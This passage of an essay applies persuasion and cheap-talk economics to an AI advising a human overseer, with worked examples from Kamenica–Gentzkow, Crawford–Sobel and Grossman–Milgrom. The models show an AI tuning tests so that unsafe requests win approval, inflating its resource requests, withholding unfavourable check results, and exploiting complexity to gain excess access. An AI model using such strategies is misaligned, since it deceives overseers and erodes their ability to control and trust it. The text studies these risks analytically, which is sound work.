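Of these terms, the study can change only the average of *m*², which grows as the results spread *m* more widely. By Bayes plausibility, the average of *m* over all possible results must equal the prior expectation of ω, and the average of E[ω²] is fixed in the same way. The lobbyist wants as much spread as possible if α is above 1/2, and so commissions a study that reveals everything, but wants no spread and commissions nothing if α is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every study is equally good for the lobbyist.

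To see why the dividing line is 1/2, suppose ω rises by 0.1, so that the lobbyist's ideal policy rises by 0.1α. An informed politician raises the policy by 0.1, which is 0.1(1 − α) more than the lobbyist wants. An uninformed politician doesn't change it, which leaves the rise 0.1α short. The first error is smaller when α is above 1/2.

The target ω* affects the size of the lobbyist's loss but not what the lobbyist reveals. Suppose ω is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.7. With a target of 2, the lobbyist's average loss is 0.225 under full disclosure and 0.325 under silence. With a target of 10, the losses are 8.145 and 8.245. Full disclosure lowers the lobbyist's average loss by 0.1 in both cases. It also lowers the politician's average loss from 0.25 to 0, however extreme the target.

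Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, whereas the lobbyist in their example never commissions a slanted study. They suggest that the real audience may not be fully rational, that real lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real lobbyists' payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### Do closer preferences make advice more informative?

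Bringing an AI's aims closer to the overseer's can make it reveal more, the same, or less. In the lobbyist example, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 turns silence into full disclosure, but moving the target closer changes nothing. In the approval case, an overseer who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 moves closer to an AI that always wants approval. The test then becomes less informative, because the AI passes 42.9% of unsafe requests instead of 4.8%.

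Kamenica and Gentzkow describe two opposing effects. If the receiver responds to information more as the sender would like, the sender benefits more from providing it. But the sender also needs less evidence to get the action it wants, so it can reveal less.

Changing the AI's aims has a more predictable effect than changing the overseer's, but the effect may be zero. Suppose the AI gains 1 from any approval, plus a weight ρ times the overseer's payoff, which is 1 for approving a safe request, −1 for approving an unsafe one and 0 for refusing. An unsafe approval is then worth 1 − ρ to the AI. If ρ is below 1, the AI still gains from every unsafe approval, so it chooses the same test as before. If ρ is above 1, it reveals everything. An AI with ρ = 0.9 gives the overseer's payoff substantial weight, but its advice benefits the overseer no more than that of an AI with ρ = 0.

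*The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) shows that giving the sender a fixed share of the receiver's payoff never makes its best signals strictly less informative, at least when payoffs depend only on the expected state. A rational receiver's payoff is convex in their beliefs, which is why information can't hurt them, and adding a share of that payoff to the sender's own gives the sender a stronger incentive to disclose. The result can fail if the sender values the receiver's payoff concavely, so that a gain counts for less when the receiver is already doing well. Informative signals leave the receiver much better off after some messages than after others, and a sender that dislikes this unevenness may withhold more.

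### Many facts at once

Yachbes and Tardos also work out how many more correct guesses the human can gain from the AI's advice in their guessing model. Think of the ones and zeros as yes-or-no facts, with the AI wanting as many "yes" guesses as possible. Let *n* be the number of facts and *R*₀ the number of correct guesses the human can expect from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that, if the AI uses a signal that is optimal for itself, the human can expect at most

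(*n* + *R*₀)/2

correct guesses. This is halfway between guessing from the prior and knowing everything. Because the human can expect to get at least half the facts right without help, the AI's advice can't raise the number of correct guesses to more than 3/2 of *R*₀.

Suppose ten facts each have a 30% chance of being true. Without advice, the human guesses "no" every time and gets 7 right on average, so the limit is 8.5.

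The proof starts by giving each guess one point if it is correct and one point if it is "yes". A guess can earn at most two points if the fact is true and one if it is false. On average, three of the ten facts are true, so the number of correct guesses plus the number of "yes" guesses can't average more than 13. The more "yes" guesses the AI obtains, the fewer correct guesses are possible.

The next step is to find a number of "yes" guesses that the AI can always obtain. Yachbes and Tardos do this with their scheme that pairs the true list with a random one. When each fact has a 30% chance of being true, the scheme gets a "yes" on 51% of them, so the AI can expect 5.1 "yes" guesses out of ten. The AI's best signal must do at least as well, which leaves at most 13 − 5.1 = 7.9 correct guesses. The general formula gives a looser limit of 8.5 because it uses a simpler lower bound for the scheme,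 which is 4.5 "yes" guesses in this case.

If the ten facts are independent, the AI can reach the 60% limit on each of them and obtain 6 "yes" guesses. The human then makes 13 − 6 = 7 correct guesses, the same number as without advice. The human can gain only if the facts are related in a way that stops the AI from reaching 6 "yes" guesses, and the human's gain in correct guesses can't exceed the AI's loss of "yes" guesses. If the relationship is weak enough that every combination of answers is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the human gains at most 0.3 correct guesses.

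Yachbes and Tardos also construct an example with six related facts in which the human may gain. Only six combinations of answers are possible. Five of the facts are each true with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.4, so the human can expect 3.1 correct guesses without advice. The AI can obtain at most 5 "yes" guesses, and one signal that achieves this also raises the human's expected correct guesses to 3.9, about 1.26 times as many (39/31). For instance, one message narrows the possibilities to two equally likely combinations. The first fact is false in both, so the human knows it is false. Each of the other five is true in exactly one of the two, so its probability is 0.5 and the human guesses "yes".

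The human can't count on this gain. If the AI said nothing, five facts would stay at 0.5, and a human who settles ties with "yes" would still make 5 "yes" guesses but get only 3.1 right. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer the more helpful signal, so the limits that Yachbes and Tardos prove apply only to how much the human might gain. The only guarantee is that advice won't leave the human worse off than relying on the prior alone. The best general limit on the ratio is unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

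The model also weights every mistake equally and adds them up. In practice, wrongly accepting one faulty component may cause the whole system to fail, even if the reviewer judged many others correctly. The model also assumes a single AI that knows every fact, whereas a real AI might know only some of them. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in a model with several senders, the receiver can capture the whole gain from information by choosing which sender to deal with, provided the senders are slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

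## What changes when the sender cannot bind itself to a reporting rule?

The AI in the approval case wins 60 approvals per 100 requests only because the overseer knows the AI will report each test result accurately. If the AI could change the result after seeing it, it would report a pass every time, because it wants approval for unsafe requests too. A reported pass would then carry no information, so the overseer's probability that a request is safe would stay at 0.3 and the overseer would refuse every request.

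Nobody can check cheap talk and it binds nobody, but it can still carry information if the two sides partly agree about what to do. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what form this information takes.

### Why exact reports break down

In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The sender knows θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's loss is (*a* − θ)² and the sender's is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is the sender's bias, which both sides know. The receiver therefore wants *a* to equal θ, and the sender wants it to equal θ + *b*. The sender might be an AI that advises on how much computing power to give each job and always wants the job to get a little more than it needs.

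Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the overseer takes the AI's reports at face value. When a job needs 0.5, the AI reports 0.62. An overseer who expects this subtracts 0.12, so the AI reports 0.74, and the overseer has to subtract more. *Comparative Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2004) describes this spiral of exaggeration and discounting. No fixed amount of inflation can end it, because the overseer could then work out θ exactly from each report and would set *a* equal to θ. The AI would do better to send the report it would normally use for θ + 0.12.

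The sender can still report the state exactly if the possible states are far enough apart. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 would claim 1/4, because that misses its ideal by only 1/16, while the truth misses it by 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, claiming 1/4 would miss by more than the truth does, so the sender would tell the truth. When the state can be any number, the sender can always gain by exaggerating a little, so it would not report the state exactly.

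### Why messages become intervals

The AI can still send vague messages, but it always picks the one that leads to the action closest to θ + *b*. For any two neighbouring actions, it prefers the lower one when θ is below some boundary and the higher one when θ is above it. Each action therefore corresponds to an unbroken interval of states, and the overseer learns only which interval contains θ.

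Suppose the boundary is at *c*, the interval below it has length *x* and the interval above it has length *y*. The overseer's best action is the midpoint of the interval, which is *c* − *x*/2 after the lower message and *c* + *y*/2 after the higher one. An AI exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two, so its ideal, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

*c* + *b* = *c* + (*y* − *x*)/4, and so *y* = *x* + 4*b*.

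Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *x*, their lengths add up to

*Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number below

½(1 + √(1 + 2/*b*)).

With *b* = 0.12, this allows two intervals, of lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The overseer sets the budget at 0.13 after the message "low" and at 0.63 after "high". An AI whose job needs 0.2 wants a budget of 0.32, so it says "low", because 0.13 is closer to 0.32 than 0.63 is. The message "low" is believable because "high" covers such a wide range that the overseer's response to it overshoots what this AI wants.

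With *b* = 0.08, three intervals fit. Their lengths are 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653, and the overseer's corresponding actions are about 0.007, 0.18 and 0.673. The lowest message applies to about 1% of jobs. Once *b* reaches 1/4, two intervals no longer fit, so the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the overseer always chooses 0.5.

### What a known bias costs

After each message, the overseer's action equals the expected value of θ. By Bayes plausibility, these actions average to the prior mean, 0.5. With *b* = 0.12, for example, 26% of actions are 0.13 and 74% are 0.63, which average to 0.5. The AI wants budgets that are 0.12 too high, but it does not raise the average budget.

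The bias reduces the information that passes between the AI and the overseer, which leaves both worse off. The overseer's error, *a* − θ, averages zero, so the AI's expected loss equals the overseer's expected loss plus *b*². For any given bias, both therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Share of the overseer's uncertainty removed | Overseer's loss | AI's loss | AI's loss if it could commit to full disclosure |
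|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 68% | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 58% | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

Uncertainty here means the variance of θ. An AI with this kind of bias would choose to commit to revealing everything. At *b* = 0.12, doing so would cut its loss by more than two-thirds and reduce the overseer's loss to zero. In the approval case, only the AI gains from being able to commit.

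When an equilibrium with three intervals exists, so do equilibria with two and with one. Crawford and Sobel suggested that people would settle on the most informative one. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which rules out equilibria where a sender in the lowest state would gain by revealing it. Everyone knows that the sender wants high actions, so a report that the state is 0 should be believable. With *b* = 0.08, an AI in state 0 wants an action of 0.08. In the two-interval equilibrium it gets 0.17, which is 0.09 too high, so it would rather reveal the state and get 0, which is only 0.08 too low. In the three-interval equilibrium it gets 0.007, which is closer to what it wants than 0 is, so only that equilibrium passes the test. People who play this game in laboratories tend to reveal even more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

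The average stays at the prior mean only if the overseer knows the AI's bias, *b*. If the overseer wrongly believed that *b* was 0 and took exact reports literally, the AI could shift the overseer's decisions by the full 0.12.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

In Crawford and Sobel's example, an AI that observes a low state wants a lower action than an AI that observes a high state. Sobel (2007) says in the lecture *Cheap Talk* that senders must differ in this way for cheap talk to convey information, because otherwise they would all choose the message with the best result. Sobel concludes that cheap talk about the quality of a product cannot be informative.

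In the approval case, the posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one message must leave the probability of safety at 0.3 or less, and the overseer refuses after that message. If any other message led to approval even occasionally, the AI would always send that one instead. So the AI never wins approval, whereas with commitment it wins approval 60% of the time.

An AI that sometimes wants a refusal can do better than one that always wants approval. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) studies decisions with two possible actions and finds that, in the sender's best equilibrium, either the sender recommends the action it prefers and the receiver obeys, or the receiver does the same thing whatever the sender says. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are safe, 20 have a mild fault and 50 have a severe one, and the AI wants approval for all but the severe cases. It recommends approving 50 requests, 60% of which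 are safe, and an overseer who requires at least a 50% chance of safety approves them. If instead 40 requests have a mild fault and 30 a severe one, the AI wants approval for 70, but only 43% of these are safe, so the overseer ignores the AI and refuses all 100.

This second AI could do better if it knew less. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) shows that giving a sender less precise information can leave both sides better off. Suppose the AI gains 1 from each approval it wants and loses 1 from each approval of a severely faulty request, and it sees only the result of a test that passes the 30 safe requests and 20 of the 40 with mild faults. The AI would rather have the failed requests refused, because 30 of them have severe faults and only 20 have mild ones. The overseer can therefore believe its recommendation of the other 50 again. The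 AI gets 50 approvals it wants, and the overseer makes 80 correct decisions instead of 70.

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who commissions a study and then, with some probability, can choose what the report says. A small increase in this probability can make the sender's payoff collapse. In the approval case, this happens once the probability exceeds 3/7. If the AI can rewrite fewer than 3 in 7 of its test results, it can compensate by choosing a stricter test, so that 3/7 of unsafe requests still get a reported pass and it keeps its 60 approvals. If it can rewrite half of them, 35 unsafe requests get a reported pass even with a perfect test, and because they outnumber the 30 safe ones, the overseer refuses every request.

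Repeated interaction can also partly substitute for commitment. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a sender who always wants the highest possible action and a receiver who wants to match the state. The sender can convey nothing if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, the receiver can keep the sender informative by threatening to ignore it permanently.

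### How much is commitment worth?

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) measures how much a sender loses by being unable to commit when its preferences are the same in every state. Such a sender must get the same payoff from every message it uses, or it would send only the best one.

"Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives" gives the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The think tank gains 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does and 0 if neither does. If the lawmaker trusted it to name the good reform, it would always name the second. Instead, it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and a third of the time when it is bad. After this recommendation, the second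 reform is 75% likely to be good, so the lawmaker is indifferent and passes it half the time. The think tank's expected gain is then 1, the same as when it recommends the first reform, which the lawmaker always passes.

In general, Lipnowski and Ravid find, such a sender becomes credible by making its self-serving messages less informative, but it can't do the same for the messages that hurt it. They prove that the sender can gain from cheap talk if and only if there is some test whose worst result would give it strictly more than it gets with no information. The think tank can gain, because the worst result of a test that reveals everything gives it 1, against 0 with no information. The AI in the approval case can't gain, because every test has some result after which the overseer refuses, and the overseer also refuses with no information.

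The payoff graph that gave the sender's best test under commitment also gives its best payoff from cheap talk. A sender with commitment can join any two points on the graph with a straight line, but a sender without it can join only points of the same height. Joining those points gives the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve on or above the graph that never falls and then rises again. The envelope replaces dips with flat lines and leaves steps unchanged.

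In the approval case, the graph is a single step with no dip, so the envelope is the graph itself, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0. The concave closure has a height of 0.6 there, so the value of commitment is the difference, 0.6. The think tank's graph has a dip because the lawmaker passes a reform when confident about either one but passes neither when unsure.

| Sender's expected payoff | No information | Cheap talk | Commitment |
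|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the approval case | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Think tank | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |

Lipnowski and Ravid show that, with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior a sender of this kind either gets its favourite outcome through cheap talk or would do strictly better if it could commit to a reporting rule. Exchanging several rounds of messages with the receiver can't raise the sender's best payoff above what it can get with a single message, though it can help the receiver.

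This kind of cheap talk is also inefficient. When the think tank recommends the second reform, the lawmaker could pass it every time without expecting to do worse, and the think tank would be better off. But if the lawmaker did that, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) finds that, outside special cases, cheap talk from a sender with fixed preferences is efficient only if the sender's favourite action is certain to be taken.

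A sender with a fixed aim can be informative about a single number if it gains from change in either direction. Lipnowski and Ravid's example is a broker who earns a fee on every trade and knows how much of an asset a client should hold. In the equilibrium that is best for the broker, he truthfully says whether the right holding is above or below the median. Both messages lead the client to trade, so the broker has no reason to prefer one. An AI product that earned money from any kind of user activity would be in a similar position.

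### Comparisons can inform when praise cannot

In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that a sender who always wants a sale can still inform the buyer when there is more than one thing to talk about. They describe a seller with two products, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer. Only the seller knows these values. The buyer will take at most one product and has an alternative, also worth a random amount between 0 and 1, that only the buyer knows about.

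Without communication, the buyer expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that product to be worth 2/3 and buys it with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because a sale is equally likely whichever product it names. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both products, but praise for one implies that the other is worse. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.722, compared with 0.75 under full information.

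Lipnowski and Ravid show that, with any number of similar products, the seller can do no better through cheap talk than to name the best one. With ten products, the probability of a sale is then 10/11, or about 91%.

Comparisons could also restore much of the steering that the AI lost in the approval case. Suppose the AI submits requests in pairs, each safe with probability 0.3 independently of the other, and says which of the two is safer. The one it names is safe unless both are unsafe, which happens 49% of the time, so it is safe with probability 0.51. That is just above the threshold, so the overseer approves it and refuses the other. As long as the AI cares only about the number of approvals, it has no reason to name the wrong one. It gets 50 approvals per 100 requests without commitment, and only about half of the approved requests are safe. The overseer makes 71 correct decisions per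 100 requests, one more than by refusing everything.

Larger batches bring the AI closer to what it could achieve with commitment. If it submits 100 requests at once and names the 59 safest, about 30 of the 59 will be safe, and the overseer will approve all 59, one fewer than the AI could get approved with commitment. The limit on how many requests it may name substitutes for commitment here, because the AI must drop one request from its list to add another unsafe one.

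The sender can make credible comparisons even if it cares more about some issues than others. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a news network wants its audience to take two scandals seriously, but cares four times as much about the first. The network can credibly say which side of a line the facts fall on, if the line is at the right angle. One message then raises the audience's estimate of the first scandal slightly, and the other raises its estimate of the second by much more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a line always exists when the sender's preferences are the same in every state and the state has at least two dimensions. Rotating the line 180 degrees swaps the two messages, so the sender must be indifferent between them at some angle along the way.

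The sender gains from this if it prefers one high estimate and one low one to two middling ones, as the seller does. A defence lawyer facing a jury that must be unanimous has the same preference, because one doubtful juror is enough to prevent a conviction. In a two-juror example, telling the jurors which half of the case is stronger lowers the chance of conviction from 25% to about 22% and makes each juror worse off on average. Information can't hurt a rational receiver who decides alone, but it can hurt receivers who decide as a group.

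Comparisons become less reliable when the options look different from the start. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best, but ignores the value of choosing none. To avoid a refusal, the adviser favours projects that will look better to the decision-maker once recommended, even when both would prefer another. An AI that wanted some plan approved might recommend a familiar plan over a better but less familiar one.

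Communication that relies on the sender's indifference is also fragile. A seller who earned slightly more on one product would have a reason to name it every time. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some communication survives if the sender might have any of several sets of preferences, provided that there are more dimensions to talk about than sets of preferences. But *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) reports a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of the informative equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model survives a different kind of slight uncertainty about what the sender wants. Steg and colleagues study a sender whose preferences depend slightly on the state and are known to the receiver. With two states, many equilibria vanish, but the sender can still get its best payoff. The pairs and batches above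 are therefore most plausible for an AI that wants approvals in general and has no favourite request.

An overseer who can check one part of a request gives the AI a stronger reason to be honest. Ball and Gao study a yes-or-no decision in *Checking Cheap Talk* (2025), where the sender always wants the same answer and the receiver can inspect one aspect of the state. In their equilibria, the sender says which aspects are strongest and the receiver inspects one of those, so the sender has no reason to point to a weak one.

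### When the overseer cannot correct for the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, if the AI revealed its favourite action, the overseer could subtract *b* to find their own. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, remove this advantage and reach the opposite conclusion about who gets their way.

In their model, the receiver chooses an action from a long range, and each action leads to an outcome. The receiver wants an outcome of 0 and the expert wants an outcome of *b*. Doing nothing leads to an outcome that is worse than *b* for both. As the action increases, the outcome follows a random path that falls at an average rate *m*, with a variance that grows by *s* for each unit increase in the action. The expert knows the whole path, while the receiver knows only *m*, *s*, *b* and the outcome of doing nothing.

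The expert recommends the smallest action that leads to its own favourite outcome, *b*. The receiver can work out that this is what the expert is doing. Smaller actions must lead to worse outcomes, or the expert would have recommended one of them. Larger actions are better on average, but the receiver doesn't know which ones. Going a distance *x* beyond the recommendation gives an expected loss of

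(*b* − *mx*)² + *sx*.

For a small *x*, this differs from the loss at the recommendation by about (*s* − 2*bm*)*x*. The receiver therefore follows the recommendation if and only if *b* is at most *s*/(2*m*).

Suppose *m* = 1, *s* = 1 and doing nothing gives an outcome of 2. The expert then gets the outcome it wants if its bias is 0.5 or less. Without an expert, the receiver would do best with an action of 1.5 and have an expected loss of 1.75. With an expert whose bias is 0.4, the outcome is 0.4, which is what the expert would have chosen with full authority. The receiver's loss is then 0.16, so it is still far better off than alone.

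Beliefs in this model still obey Bayes plausibility, so the expected outcome of any particular action, averaged over all possible recommendations, equals its prior value. But the average result no longer stays where the receiver wants it. The advice is precise, and the result moves away from the receiver's preferred outcome by the full bias every time. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, a known bias destroys information without shifting the average result.

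If the range of actions were unlimited, the receiver would override an expert with a larger bias. In a short enough range, the expert can get its way with any bias, as long as the receiver still prefers the expert's favourite outcome to the result of doing nothing. The path may then never get down to *b*, the expert's favourite outcome. If it doesn't, the expert recommends the lowest point available, and every other action is worse for both. The receiver can't tell whether this has happened, and the risk of moving away from the best available action deters it from making even a small adjustment.

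Aybas and Callander also give an example without random paths. The actions are whole numbers. The expert recommends the one that leads to *b*, and the receiver knows that the ideal action is either one or two steps higher. Every other action leads to an outcome of 100*b*, which is much worse for the receiver. If the two possibilities are equally likely, guessing has an even chance of producing that outcome, so the receiver accepts the recommendation despite knowing that one of the next two actions is better.

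Advice from an AI with superhuman expertise could resemble this on design tasks. Suppose an AI proposes a large piece of software, and the overseer knows that such proposals tend to give the AI somewhat more access than it needs. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the overseer would reduce the access by the right amount. In practice, the overseer may not know which parts to change or whether the program would still work afterwards, so it may be rational to accept the proposal unchanged.

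The expert's power in this model comes from how little its recommendation reveals about the alternatives, which greater knowledge doesn't guarantee. As the random wandering shrinks, the largest bias that the receiver will tolerate over an unlimited range shrinks towards zero, however much the expert knows. Some kinds of ignorance in the receiver don't protect the expert either. If the receiver is unsure only whether the expert is biased, it does best to compromise between trusting the advice and correcting it, and the expert then starts to exaggerate again. An expert with a large bias must also know the whole range of available actions. An AI that understood only some of the options would lose part of its power, because its recommendation would no longer be a warning against the rest.

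The overseer in this model also has to choose once, without first testing a small change. Babbling remains an equilibrium, but Aybas and Callander argue for their equilibrium on the grounds that it survives when the two sides share a language and the expert can use it to propose something better for both.

The expert's power depends on an equilibrium that disappears if the expert's favourite outcome is worse for the receiver than the status quo, unless doing nothing is the only option. Approving an unsafe request in the approval case is such an outcome, because the overseer would rather refuse it. Complexity therefore gives an AI the most room to steer when the overseer wants the work done anyway and the open question is how to do it.

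## What if every statement must be provable but silence is allowed?

In the approval case, an AI that can say anything wins no approvals, because it would call every request safe. Under verifiable disclosure, the AI must either prove a true statement, which can be vague, or say nothing. A written guarantee can enforce this rule. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a diamond that the buyer can return if a third party finds that it weighs less than the seller stated.

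Grossman and Milgrom showed that when sellers of poor goods keep quiet, rational buyers don't assume the goods are of average quality.

### Why silence gives bad news away

Suppose an AI submits a plan whose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The overseer grants a budget equal to the expected quality, and the AI always wants a larger budget. The AI can prove the quality without giving anything up, and the overseer knows this.

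If the AI never proved anything, the overseer would grant 2.5 every time. An AI with a plan of quality 4 would do better to prove it and get 4. Only an AI with a plan of quality 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, so the overseer would grant 2 after silence. An AI with a plan of quality 3 would then gain by proving it. That would leave qualities 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a plan of quality 2 would prove it too. The overseer would therefore take silence to mean a quality of 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

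Vague statements don't help the AI either. In another of Grossman's examples, a seller says that a box holds at least six apples. Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman assumes that the buyer and seller will never deal with each other again, so the argument doesn't depend on reputation.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as possible, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom also explains why babbling, which is always possible in cheap talk, isn't a sensible prediction here. A buyer might resolve to ignore the salesman, but would not do so after seeing proof that the product was good.

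The AI gains nothing on average from unravelling, because the average budget is 2.5 whether it proves every plan's quality or none. But it can't stay silent, because proving a good plan's quality gets it a larger budget. An overseer who drew no conclusion from silence would be easier to steer, and experiments suggest that some people draw none. If the overseer granted 2.5 after every silence, the AI would prove only qualities 3 and 4, and the average budget would rise to 3.

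In the approval case, the AI proves that the safe requests are safe, and the overseer refuses the rest. The AI gets 30 approvals per 100 requests, half of what it could get by committing to the best test, and the overseer makes no mistakes.

Unravelling is less certain when the overseer would approve by default. If 60% of requests were safe, the AI could stay silent and still get all of them approved. But there is also an equilibrium in which the overseer takes silence as a sign of danger and the AI proves that each safe request is safe. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that when the receiver has only a few possible actions, a sender with a good case may not mind being grouped with weaker ones, as long as the receiver still says yes.

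### When the overseer can't tell what the AI is hiding

Unravelling also requires the overseer to know that the AI has evidence. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, the sender sometimes has no evidence and can't prove that it has none.

Suppose the AI can prove its plan's quality only half the time, whatever that quality is. Take eight typical plans, two of each quality from 1 to 4, and suppose the AI can prove the quality of one plan in each pair. In equilibrium, it discloses its proof for the plans of quality 3 and 4 and withholds it for those of quality 1 and 2. The overseer then hears nothing about six plans, the two with withheld proof and the four without proof. Their qualities add up to 13, so the overseer grants 13/6, or about 2.17, after silence. This is more than the AI would get by proving a quality of 2 and less than it would get by proving a quality of 3, so it has no reason to change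 what it discloses. The AI gets more than twice what its worst plans deserve, but it also gets only 2.17 for a plan of quality 4 that it can't prove.

If the AI has evidence 80% of the time, silence is more suspicious. An AI that hides only plans of quality 1 gets 1.75 after silence, so it now does better to prove a quality of 2. Proving a 2 becomes the better choice once the AI has evidence more than two-thirds of the time. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) describes this as the general pattern in Dye's model: the more likely the sender is to have evidence, the less selectively it discloses.

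In the approval case, a lack of evidence only hurts the AI, because the overseer refuses by default. If the AI can prove safety for half of the safe requests, it gets 15 approvals per 100 requests, because the overseer can't tell the other 15 safe requests from the 70 unsafe ones.

Even when the overseer knows the AI has evidence, they may not know how much. Milgrom notes that the salesman result assumes the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". Suppose the AI runs independent checks, each of which passes 80% of safe requests and 40% of unsafe ones. If the overseer knows that the AI ran two checks and both passed, the probability that the request is safe rises from 0.3 to 0.63, and they approve it.

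Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that the AI ran two checks or five. An AI that ran five and passed two or three can show two passes and hide the other results. An overseer who expects this puts the probability of safety at only 0.34 after seeing two passes, and refuses. The overseer also refuses an AI that ran only two checks and passed both, because it can't prove that there weren't any others.

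Antić and Pei study a chain of people who pass evidence along. Each person receives whatever the previous one disclosed, makes one new observation and wants the next person to be optimistic. Nobody knows how much evidence earlier people dropped. When messages get through more reliably, people disclose more selectively, the opposite of what happens in Dye's model. Each good observation passed on also suggests that people dropped another run of bad ones, and these runs get longer as communication improves. In the equilibria that Antić and Pei consider reasonable, people eventually pass on only the most favourable kind of observation, because nothing weaker makes up for the bad evidence it implies.

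### When proof is costly or incomplete

Proof may cost more than it is worth. If proving a plan's quality cost 2.5 units of budget, even an AI with a plan of quality 4 would stay silent, because it would get 2.5 by staying silent and only 1.5 after paying for the proof. At a cost of 1.2, the outcome depends on what the overseer expects. An overseer who expects proof only for plans of quality 4 grants 2 after silence. An AI with a plan of quality 3 would then stay silent, because proving it would leave only 1.8. But if the overseer also expects proof for plans of quality 3, they grant only 1.5 after silence, so that AI does better by proving its plan's quality.

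Grossman describes a doctor who has done important research on ulcers. A patient might need years of medical training to understand it. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could easily check that. An AI that understands a plan much better than its overseer may also have difficulty making a claim that the overseer can both understand and check.

Grossman's solution is a warranty. A patient doesn't need to understand the doctor's record if the doctor pays whenever the illness returns. Buyers take an offer of less than full compensation as a sign that the seller expects to pay often, so even sellers of poor products offer a full warranty. This works only if both sides can later see whether the product failed, and if the seller can pay.

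The overseer may also lack the time to read all the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. Suppose the overseer knows that the AI ran ten of the checks described above, but has time to read only two results, which the AI chooses. An unsafe request passes at least two of the ten checks about 95% of the time, so seeing two passes raises the probability of safety only from 0.3 to 0.31. The overseer can't treat the AI's silence about the other eight checks as a bad sign, because the AI could report only two. An overseer who read all ten results and approved requests with seven or more passes would approve 88% of safe requests and only 5% of unsafe ones.

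In other cases, the sender can prove some facts and only assert others. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of a job applicant who is unskilled with probability 1/2, and a financial analyst or an accountant with probability 1/4 each. Skilled applicants have a degree, but it doesn't show which skill they have. The applicant values a finance job at 2, an accounting job at 1 and rejection at 0. The firm gains 1 from placing a skilled applicant in the right job and loses 2 from any other hire.

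In the best equilibrium, analysts show the degree and ask for the finance job. Accountants also show it, but ask for each job half the time. Two-thirds of the degree holders who ask for the finance job are analysts, so the firm is indifferent and hires half of them. A skilled applicant therefore expects 1 from either request, and an unskilled one gets nothing. The average over all applicants is 0.5, compared with 0 from cheap talk alone and 1.125 with commitment. Wu finds that in equilibrium, evidence generally divides the states into groups, and the sender relies on cheap talk within each group.

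### Selective silence about antidepressants

Published drug trials are a well-documented case of selective disclosure. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, and specify their methods in advance. The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

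| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

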